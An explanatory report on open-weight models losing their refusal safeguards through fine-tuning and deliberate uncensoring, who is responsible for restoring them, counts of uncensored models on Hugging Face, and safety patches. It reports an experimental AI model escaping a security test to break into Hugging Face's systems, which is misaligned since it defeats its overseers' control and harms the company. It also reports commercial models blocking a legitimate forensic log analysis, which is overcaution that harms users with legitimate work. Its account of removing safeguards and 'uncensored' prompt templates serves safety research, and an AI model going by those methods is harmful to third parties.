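# Who is responsible for restoring safeguards in community fine-tunes of open-weight models

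## How open-weight models are modified, and how they lose their safeguards

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba all publish such models, usually after training them to refuse harmful requests. These trained refusals are the models' safeguards. Other people adapt the models and publish the results as community fine-tunes, most visibly on Hugging Face, a public site (a "hub") for hosting models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, which announced the company's agreement to buy the site, that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share more than 3 million models.

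Much of this adaptation is ordinary and useful, such as making a model better at writing code or teaching it a language that its developer neglected. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of the published versions exist specifically to disable safeguards. Others have lost some of theirs unintentionally. It is unclear who should restore the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes it as "not yet settled" who bears responsibility when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

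### Weights, and what people do to them

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. To produce a reply, software converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and picks a likely next fragment of a word. It repeats this for each fragment. Training means adjusting the weights until the output improves by some measure. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, after which it continues text well but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Safety training comes next. Developers train the model on sample requests with suitable replies, including refusals. They then ask people to compare the model's replies, and adjust the weights towards the ones people prefer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes this kind of training as typical practice before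 a release.

A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in the same weights as its grammar, factual knowledge and coding ability, not in a separate part of the file. Anyone who changes those weights for another reason may therefore change that tendency too.

The basic kind of change is fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as training a model on additional data after its initial training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one file, in the hope of joining their strengths. If one parent no longer refuses anything, the merged model may not either. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which maps how such models spread, describes people merging them with other models to gain abilities such as reasoning. Compression, or quantisation, stores each number less precisely, so that the file shrinks enough to run on a laptop. A compressed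 copy of a model that never refuses will generally not refuse either. Whether compression can also weaken intact safeguards is a separate question. Tse and colleagues list both quantisation and merging among the changes that trained-in safeguards would have to survive, and judge that current safeguards typically fail under at least some of those changes.

### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

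An uncensored model is a community fine-tune whose maker deliberately removed its safeguards. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, this once took time and deep expertise. The process is now automated and requires little of either. Makers often advertise the removal in the model's name or description, because users want a model that doesn't refuse.

Safeguards can also be lost by accident, which is harder to see. Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the classic demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in October 2023. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless, everyday instructions and answers. One model was Meta's Llama 2, which has open weights, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. For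 Llama 2, they followed the officially recommended procedure. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 12.1% and 23.9%, while training on data the researchers had chosen to be harmful raised them far more. The accidental loss was therefore partial. The fine-tuned Llama 2 still avoided the worst grade on more than four in five harmful requests, so a developer who tried half a dozen of them might well have noticed nothing. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes without settling between them: the model may forget its earlier safety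 training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. When they mixed refusal examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

Other research supports this finding, which would be thin evidence alone because it rests on two models from 2023, with a third model as the judge. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews later studies that found the same weakening, and notes that the choice of harmless examples matters. One explanation collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* is that safety training acts mainly on the opening words of a reply and on a small part of the weights, which would make it easy to overwrite. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured public fine-tunes from the hub and found uneven losses there too.

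### The chain of actors

Several parties may stand between the base model (the safety-trained model the original developer released) and the end user. Each sees a different part of what happened to the model.

| Actor | What it usually knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer: trains and releases the base model | How it trained and tested the base model; little about what happens to copies | Training, documentation, the form of release, later versions |
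| Modifier: changes the weights and publishes the result | Its own data and method; often little about the original safety training | The weights of its version, the description, whether its page stays up |
| Repackager: converts the model into compressed formats | The source model's name and public description | File format; which models to convert; its own copies |
| Hub: hosts the files | What people upload and write about it; not what they do with downloads | What each page displays, checks on uploads, access, removal from its own site |
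| Deployer: puts the model into a product or service | Its product and customers; often not how the modifier trained the model | Choice of model, external filters, permissions, the product itself |
| User | What they want and why | Their requests, or the whole model if they run their own copy |

The original developer knows the most about how the safeguards were made but can do very little about copies already in circulation. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI returned its closed model GPT-4o to the previous version after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. It could publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only where downstream developers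 choose to adopt it.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that people who modify someone else's model may lack the access or information to identify the risks they have added, while the upstream developer cannot predict every modification. Firms that deploy the modified models face both problems. According to Han and Takahashi, these firms load fine-tunes from a hub without the training recipe or the budget to redo the safety training, and must then decide whether to ship the model, withhold it or patch it.

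Repackagers are easy to overlook because they don't make a model more capable, but they determine how many people can run it. 10a Labs found that they are mostly not the people who remove the safeguards, that they work from public pages without visible coordination, and that some convert models on request through semi-automated systems. Those who do may publish a copy without forming any opinion of the model. The roles can also overlap. One company in the same study commissioned an uncensored model and sold access to it.

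### What "restoring" can mean

In the narrow sense, restoring safeguards means repairing the weights, either by retraining the fine-tune or by applying a safety patch, a change to the finished model that brings the refusals back. Anyone with a copy and enough skill can attempt this. But the repaired model is a new file, and the old one keeps circulating until people replace it. A repair can also make the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

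A deployer can instead leave the weights unchanged and add external filters, typically a second model that screens requests and replies. These filters protect only the deployer's own customers. Casper and colleagues stress that anyone who holds the weights can switch the filters off. The filters are nearly useless for an uncensored model on a private computer. Tse and colleagues still consider them useful against accidental misuse and unsophisticated abuse, which seems right for a firm that only wants its own chatbot to behave well.

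Withdrawal is the bluntest remedy. The modifier or the hub takes the model down, or the deployer pulls the product. This doesn't restore any safeguards, since the weights stay as they were, but it stops one source of supply. Its effect depends on how many copies exist elsewhere. 10a Labs describe a prolific repackager whose account disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection, while downstream copies of its files persisted.

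### Able, obliged, liable

The question of who is responsible for restoring safeguards combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is who has the access, knowledge and skill to restore them. The second is who has a duty to do so under a law, a contract or a site's rules. The third is who pays compensation if nobody restores them and someone is harmed.

Being able to restore a fine-tune's safeguards doesn't create a duty to do so. A researcher with no connection to a fine-tune could download it, repair it and publish the repaired version, but hardly anyone would say the researcher must. A party can also have a duty it cannot fulfil, as an original developer would if a law required it to fix every derivative of its model. And a party may have to pay even if it could not have repaired anything, because some liability rules apply regardless of fault.

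*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. The model developer would answer for training and release, the hub for what it displays and checks, the product builder for permissions and deployment, and the user for deliberate misuse. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, separates what governments should require before any harm from who should answer afterwards, and considers the former the harder question. The principle works well when the party in control knows what it is controlling, but when safeguards are lost by accident, it often doesn't know. The deployer controls whether the chatbot goes live and the modifier controlled the training that weakened the safeguards, but it may well be that neither knew about the loss. One could reply that both could have tested the model,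 but that reply depends on what a careful person should have checked rather than on who had control, and people disagree about how much checking to expect of a hobbyist or a firm with five employees.

Williams and colleagues set out some policy options that impose duties and others that rely on compensation. Lawmakers could require those who modify models, or the original developers, to reduce the risks of modification. Or they could add no new duties and clarify how tort law, under which an injured person sues for damages, applies. These approaches overlap, since someone who must pay for carelessness has in effect a duty to take care. But a regulator can enforce a duty before anyone comes to harm, whereas a claim for damages usually has to wait for an injury and a claimant with the means to sue.

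### Two example chains

Two invented cases make it possible to compare what different rules would do.

In **Chain A**, the safeguards are lost by accident. A modifier fine-tunes a safety-trained base model on programming examples and publishes it on a hub as a coding model, with a description that doesn't mention safety. A small firm likes its answers to technical questions and uses it unchanged in a customer chatbot. Neither knows that the fine-tuning weakened the safeguards. A customer asks something that the base model would have refused to answer, acts on the reply and comes to harm. Qi and colleagues imagined a similar case in 2023, in which the maker of a chatbot for high-school students trusts the original safety training too much, and they warned of both harm and legal liability.

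The firm in Chain A has good reason to want the safeguards back. If it knew they had been lost, it would probably add filters, apply a patch or choose another model. But it does not know, and the modifier, who was best placed to tell it, never tested for the problem.

In **Chain B**, a hobbyist deliberately strips the safeguards from a base model and publishes the result on a hub as an uncensored model. A repackager compresses it to run on an ordinary computer and publishes the copy under a separate account. An app maker builds the compressed copy into an app, and someone uses the app to harm a third party.

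In Chain B, the model is openly labeled as lacking safeguards, and nobody who handles it after the original developer wants them restored. A patch would be of little use, because the people who would have to install it chose the model for its lack of refusals. The remaining options are to withdraw the model or to adopt a rule that compels one of those later parties to act. An injured third party in Chain B is also worse placed than the customer in Chain A, who at least bought something from an identifiable firm. The third party has no contract with anyone in the chain, may be unable to identify the user or the hobbyist, and may find that only the developer who put the safeguards in has the money to pay.

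## How many uncensored models there are, and who makes and uses them

Researchers have mapped supply chains like Chain B in some detail because the people in them mostly work in public and label what they publish. Their counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000. Much of the difference comes from what each count included, and the number of distinct models is probably a few thousand.

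### The 10a Labs census

10a Labs made the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific makers, which gave 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a page on Hugging Face with its own files, and the same weights can appear in several. 10a Labs then used GPT-5 to sort the candidates in a single pass, which rejected 30.3% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

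Makers removed a model's safeguards roughly 3,500 times, and users can download from some 12,000 pages, so the right figure depends on whether the question is about makers or users. Both figures have an error of unknown size. 10a Labs acknowledge that no person checked GPT-5's decisions and that they did not measure how many models it misjudged or how many the searches missed.

Uncensored models are a tiny part of the site. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, so the census covers a little under half a percent of them. Uncensored models still aren't hard to find, since anyone can search the site for "uncensored".

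The number of uncensored models is growing quickly. Makers published about 89 originals a month for 22 months, then about 338 a month for the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the jump to a tool, released in late 2025, that automates the removal of safeguards. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Other methods would then account for around 155 a month, still well above 89, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. But a fifth of the originals don't show how their makers produced them, and some of those may have come from the tool too. The earlier average may also be too low, because a search in 2026 would miss models that their makers had already deleted.

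### Why other counts differ

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported 11,598 uncensored models in August 2025. They gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by keyword, and then looked at how the models were related. A model probably lacks safeguards if its page shows that it descends from an uncensored model or that its maker trained it on a dataset of harmful material, even if its description doesn't say so. An algorithm trained on about 2,400 labelled models made this inference for the rest. On the labelled models, its precision was 98.9%, compared with 82.6% for keywords alone.

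Lin and colleagues used a much broader definition than 10a Labs did. They counted any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. Their list therefore includes models that never had safeguards to restore, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 (a general-purpose base model that Mistral released without moderation mechanisms) and old research models like GPT-Neo.

Lin and colleagues also describe the 11,598 as coming from over 700,000 models on Hugging Face. Dividing one number by the other would give a misleading percentage, because the 700,000 figure dates from June 2024, a year before they collected their data, and they classified only the 17,104 candidates.

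*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025. It searched names, tags and descriptions for keywords, including broad ones such as "roleplay" and "unlock", and kept ambiguous cases. Some of the 8,608 are presumably ordinary models for interactive fiction, since 10a Labs discarded almost a third of its own search results.

Journalists have used simpler counts, which give lower totals than the census. In May 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, reported over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024, but this covers only those modified by one particular method. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that more than 6,500 models carried at least one of three tags in July 2026. A tag search finds only the models whose makers chose that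 tag, so the lower totals don't mean that the supply shrank after the census.

| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that matched keywords, with ambiguous cases kept | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories since January 2024 that GPT-5 linked to safeguard removal | 12,360, of which 3,471 originals |
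| NPR | May 2026 | Models modified by one method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

The two largest totals are closer when compressed copies are excluded. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their models as compressed versions, which leaves about 2,950, not far from the 3,471 originals in the census. The match is partly luck, because the periods and definitions differ, but it supports an estimate in the low thousands.

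All of these counts depend on what people write about their models, so they would miss the coding model in Chain A, whose maker has nothing to disclose.

### Whether the models live up to the label

A description that promises no refusals is only the maker's word. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the replies, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cite 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint.)

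A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Sokhansanj tested the direct originals of only a few of the 20 modified models, so the two averages largely compare different models. One of the five unmodified models, from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of requests, and without it the unmodified average falls to about 14%. Some requests were also unsafe only by the standards of Chinese regulation, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. A model that writes the poem has become less restricted, but most readers wouldn't consider it more dangerous.

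Lin and colleagues ran a similar check with 55 harmful requests. Their uncensored models answered 69% of them, compared with 23% for their safety-trained models. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, which is cruder than reading each reply, but two AI judges also rated the uncensored models' replies as far more harmful. Compression made little difference, as the compressed copies they tested answered 68% of requests, compared with 72% for the uncensored models they were made from.

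In both studies, even the uncensored models refused or failed to answer at least a fifth of the requests. Removal of safeguards is often incomplete, and it may also make a model less capable. The Combating Terrorism Center, which has tested models on terrorism-related requests, reports that models stripped of safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals. Sokhansanj argues that makers need not sacrifice capability, because only about 3% of replies were errors or nonsense, but a model can write fluently and still have become worse at difficult work.

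The base models are still improving. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it in September 2026. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that make uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackage them. Only about a quarter of the makers also repackage models. Most makers (61%) published only one model. Repackaging is far more concentrated, as three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies.

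These three accounts choose models in different ways. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes requests from the public, and four fifths of its output is uncensored models. Another, with 936, chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third, run by a student, has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, only 364 of them uncensored. A rule based on what a repackager knew would treat the account that searched for keywords very differently from the student's, though a compressed copy from either works the same way for whoever downloads it.

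According to 10a Labs, 57% of uncensored models derive from Western base models, chiefly Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models, and 38% from Chinese ones, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed around half. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's popularity, because makers modify whichever models are widely used. A duty on original developers in one country would therefore miss a large share of uncensored models.

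Copies also keep uncensored models available after the originals are withdrawn, because the copies are under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the distribution is uneven. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, and the remaining originals average fewer than two each. The vanished account with 936 copies, which 10a Labs give as an example, belonged to a repackager, not to the maker of an original.

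Lin and colleagues found broader support when they searched five other hosting platforms for the models on their list. They found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Most were on OpenCSG or ModelScope, where the descriptions named Hugging Face as the source. ModelScope had 1,670, which casts some doubt on Sokhansanj's decision to discount it partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. However, some of the 1,670 may be ordinary base models, which are also on the list.

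10a Labs concludes that the repackagers are the narrowest point in the chain, so changing what a few accounts do would affect more of the supply than pursuing a thousand makers. That seems right in the short run, but the effect might not last, because conversion is largely automatic and someone else could take over the work. It is also hard to find out who runs these accounts. Sokhansanj tried to trace the person behind one of the best-known ones and found only a company registered in England under a similar name, which would give the injured third party in Chain B little basis for a lawsuit.

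### What downloads reveal about use

Hugging Face's published download figures count every request for a model's files, including requests from software, as Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report*. The figures therefore don't measure the number of users. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year but no users, and a company may download a model once, keep its own copy and serve thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads track other measures of use well, but they studied about 1,500 mainstream models, and the same may not hold for uncensored ones.

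Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but this average is a poor guide to how often the typical hobbyist's uncensored model is downloaded. The ten most downloaded models on their list account for nearly half of the total, and most of the ten are general-purpose models from Mistral or the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families. Only about 8% of the models on the list passed 10,000 downloads.

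Sokhansanj gives a more useful total of 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, excluding 837 repositories that had no download figures. One ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time, so uncensored models are a niche by this measure. Their downloads are also concentrated, with five accounts responsible for 60.6% of them.

It is harder to tell whether people use the compressed copies. 10a Labs regard compression as the step that makes a model practical to deploy, but in Sokhansanj's data compressed versions make up 47.5% of repositories and only 10.1% of downloads. Sokhansanj infers that most people prefer the full-size files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also reports a low share for compressed models, about 4% of downloads across Hugging Face as a whole.

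The 10.1% figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as full-size. In the same data, the largest repackager, which specializes in making compressed copies, alone accounts for 21.5% of downloads.

Hugging Face's figures also leave out other registries. The most important is Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, which has its own library of ready-compressed models. Among the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the instructions mention Ollama in 43% of cases and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of uncensored models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library makes it easy to install. None of these studies reports how often people download uncensored models from Ollama.

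Even these traces stop once a model is on a private machine, because it can run without an internet connection and neither the hub nor the original developer sees what anyone asks it. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, provides rare evidence about privately run models. Over 293 days, it found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running Ollama in a way that left them open to the internet. On almost half of them, the model could run code or operate other systems.

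The Hacker News (2026) reported that 201 of these computers used "uncensored" prompt templates, standing instructions that tell a model to ignore its limits. TechInformed adds that this is a minimum, because the researchers could read the instructions in only some responses. The count amounts to about one computer in a thousand, but it doesn't show what share of users run uncensored models. A prompt template doesn't change a model's weights, a truly uncensored model needs no such instructions, and people who leave their computers open to strangers may differ from other users.

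### Applications and documented misuse

Software built on uncensored models gives a better idea of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the automated removal tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama becoming easier to use. General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each.

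10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. The malicious category covers tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also any application whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of lawful erotica. Lin and colleagues reported a far lower figure. Two security professionals manually reviewed the GitHub projects, identified 229 that used models on their list, and judged only 14 of them, about 6%, to be designed for malicious services. They classed all 14 as "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot imitating Hitler. They considered most of the others benign.

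The two samples differ in date and method, and the true share could have risen between them. But the 25% reflects one firm's definition of malice as much as developers' behaviour. GitHub projects are also often small experiments. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (similar to "likes") in total, an average of seven each.

Commercial services are more worrying. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running models from their list, and 43 of these offered adult role-play or storytelling, or help with hacking and malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships for up to $99.99 a month. Its users had shared role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and some found ways around the company's rules after it began removing these scenarios. The researchers also found 32 posts about uncensored models among 16,106 listings on three underground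 forums. Most of the posts advertised applications, while others taught readers to build their own.

Beyond this, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls was referred to a tool for removing safeguards. These cases show intent, or at least boasting, but they do not establish how often an uncensored model enabled a crime that would otherwise have failed. That would be hard for anyone to establish, because private use is not visible to outsiders.

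### Why people want models without safeguards

Much of the demand is for sexual content and fiction. Lin and colleagues searched the models' tags and descriptions for stated purposes and found 3,446 models for erotic or other adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling, 413 for offensive cybersecurity, and 390 for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which safety-trained models sometimes refuse reasonable questions. Lin and colleagues classify all of these purposes as "malicious functionalities", though people who write fiction or work in medicine might dispute that label.

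Some professional uses require a model that will produce harmful material. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police may use them to simulate attacks. NCITE (2026) brought "jailbroken" models to the US Congress in April to show members how people might exploit them.

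Others object in principle to companies setting the limits. The developer of the automated removal tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. The complaint about concentrated power can be fair without justifying unrestricted models, since a model that will help with anything will also help someone plan a bombing. Sokhansanj suggests a middle course in which communities or individuals adapt a model's values to their own, so that people who dislike one company's rules don't have to choose a model without any.

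The best-known example used by critics of company-set limits comes from a security breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the agent was later found to be an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face wanted to have an AI model read a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had first turned to an unnamed leading US developer.

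Hugging Face then analysed the log on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The episode is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence for uncensored models, because Hugging Face used the ordinary release of GLM-5.2, not a version with its safeguards removed. The company wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenMined, which develops technology for controlled data sharing, thinks a commercial provider could have made a narrow exception if it could have verified who was asking and where the log came from.

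## An audit of public fine-tunes and an attempt to patch them

Accidental losses of safeguards don't show up in counts of labelled models, so finding them requires testing. In November 2026 Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), compared 20 public models with safety-trained base models from the same families, and tried to repair all 20 with a patch that needs no further training. They found real but uneven losses. The patch raised the average safety score in every group they tested, but it lowered the overall score of seven models. There are also good reasons to distrust the exact numbers.

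### Choosing and scoring the models

Han and Takahashi used a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. Among recent text models with one to two billion weights, small enough for an ordinary laptop, they took the four with the most fine-tunes and collected 2,688 models derived from them. They kept the 1,298 whose descriptions contained words about training or safety, and had an AI model check what each description documented. Only 147 of these descriptions mentioned any safety intention or measure, and only 65 covered all four of the task, the training method, the data and safety.

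They then picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models. The main group of 14 has nine models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family (one billion weights) and five from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (1.7 billion), counting the safety-trained base in each. They also added two groups of five, from an 8-billion-weight Llama and a 27-billion-weight Qwen, to test whether the results hold for larger models. The 20 derivatives include coding assistants, models that operate other software, content filters, models trained on harmful dialogue and models whose makers had removed the refusals.

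Each model answered prompts from 15 public benchmarks containing 12,538 prompts in total. About 60% of the prompts were used to build the patch and the rest for scoring. Five benchmarks test whether a model complies with harmful requests, including attempts to talk it out of refusing, and five test whether it helps with cyberattacks. Three measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound alarming, and two test knowledge and reasoning. Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote.

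This gives four scores from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. A safety score of 60 means the model did not comply with 60% of harmful requests. An over-refusal score of 60 means it accepted 60% of harmless ones.

### Uneven losses

The table shows each base model's score, followed by the average score of the models derived from it.

| Group | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average of the four |
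|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights (8 derivatives) | 55.8 → 50.9 | 61.0 → 56.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 | 16.9 → 7.3 | 40.2 → 36.1 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion (4) | 64.0 → 64.7 | 62.3 → 60.1 | 46.4 → 26.3 | 31.2 → 22.0 | 51.0 → 43.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion (4) | 64.6 → 66.0 | 74.9 → 66.6 | 35.1 → 31.3 | 36.5 → 23.1 | 52.8 → 46.7 |
| Qwen, 27 billion (4) | 55.0 → 52.7 | 66.5 → 66.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 | 51.4 → 43.0 | 54.4 → 50.8 |

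The small Llama models lost 4.9 points on safety and about as many on cyber misuse. The small Qwen models were on average as safe as their base, but they refused almost three quarters of the harmless requests, compared with a little over half for the base. Restoring their original behaviour would mean fewer refusals. The average change in safety was also small in both larger groups. The most consistent loss was in general ability, which fell by between 8 and 14 points in every group.

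Two models account for most of the 4.9-point average loss. One is Meta's own Llama 3.2 before its instruction and safety training, which isn't a community fine-tune and had no safety training to lose. Han and Takahashi included it partly to see whether the patch would work on such a model. Excluding this model lowers the average loss to about 3.1 points. The other is a fine-tune that lost 14.2 points. The remaining six lost little more than one point on average.

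The fine-tune that lost 14.2 points also shows that a model's description can be a poor guide to its behavior. Its page said it was trained on a content-safety dataset, yet it did far worse than its base on both safety and cyber misuse. An instruction-following model from the same family, whose page didn't mention safety, improved by 6.2 points on safety and 11.6 on cyber misuse. One small Qwen model came with a note about how its training handled refusals. It gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on over-refusal, so it had mostly learned to refuse more requests, harmless ones included.

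The results for coding models are closest to Chain A, the case of accidental loss. None of the four coding models across the four groups had a safety note on its page, and all four scored lower on safety than their bases, by 3.1, 4.1, 13.3 and 13.5 points. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Chain A is an ordinary event. A firm that tried a few dozen requests would probably miss a loss of 3 points but might notice a loss of 13.

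Medical models vary in a similar way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several with the general models they were fine-tuned from and found that one series became consistently safer and three became less safe. It concludes that safety survives medical fine-tuning only when developers design for it, and that testing should be mandatory.

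### A patch taken from the base model

Han and Takahashi call their patch the Safety Direction Adapter. When a safety-trained model receives a harmful request, its internal activity changes in a recognisable way, and the patch relies on enough of this pattern surviving fine-tuning to be useful. The researchers measure the pattern once on the base model, store it as a small add-on file, and load that file onto any fine-tune of the same family. For the small models, the measurement took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. An operator can also unload the add-on. Further training takes much more computation and must be repeated for each model, while an external filter does not change the model itself.

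The bet has some independent support. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar patch, tested on public fine-tunes for medicine, law and finance. In a test on a medical model, a signal from the base model worked better than one measured on the fine-tune itself.

To judge a patch, one needs to know how much the fine-tune had lost in the first place. Han and Takahashi use a measure called gap recovery, the share of the lost score that the patch wins back:

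gap recovery (%) = 100 × (patched − unpatched) / (base − unpatched)

A recovery of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it returned the fine-tune to the base model's score. On safety in the small Llama group, the base scored 55.8, the unpatched fine-tunes 50.9 and the patched ones 59.3. Fine-tuning had lowered the score by 4.9 points and the patch raised it by 8.4, a recovery of about 171%. (The published figure is 173%, and the difference is due to rounding.) On the average of all four scores, fine-tuning had lowered the score by about 4.2 points and the patch raised it by 2.3, a recovery of roughly 55%.

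Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the patch. The first means that the patched models are more cautious than the base model was. The second is lower mainly because the patch left general ability unchanged at 7.3 and slightly increased over-refusal. The first figure would matter more to a firm worried only about harmful answers, but a firm that also needs a usable product would have to look at all four scores separately, since the average can hide a bad result on one of them.

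Gap recovery is also unstable when the loss is small, because the formula divides by it. The models in the 27-billion-weight Qwen group had lost only 2.3 points on safety, so a gain of 5.6 points counts as a recovery of more than 200%. The measure is meaningless where the fine-tunes had lost nothing, and Han and Takahashi calculate it only for losses of more than one point. For the small Qwen group, they instead report that the patch raised safety from 64.7 to 68.2, above the base model's 64.0.

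They tried six ways of measuring the signal, and some were much less precise than others. One raised the small Qwen models' score on cyber misuse by 26.8 points, to 86.8, but the models then accepted only 4.6% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test. A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on any test made up of harmful requests, so a safety score alone is weak evidence that a patch works.

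### SafetyLock and RESTA

Two earlier repair methods did much better in their original papers. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SafetyLock, which also takes a safety signal from the base model and applies it to fine-tunes. They fine-tuned three models themselves, with between 8 and 123 billion weights, and claim that SafetyLock can cut the rate of harmful responses from 60% to below 1%. After they trained the smallest model on ordinary instructions, it gave the worst grade of answer to 54% of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled. The published rate with SafetyLock was 0.03%, which is probably a misprint, since one failure in 330 would be 0.3%. The effects of training on openly harmful data were harder to undo, but SafetyLock still cut the rate from 70% to 3.3%.

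SafetyLock also worked well when Zhu and colleagues attacked the patched model with prompts designed to get around refusals. It seemed to have little effect on other requests, as the share of normal responses to 500 ordinary prompts fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

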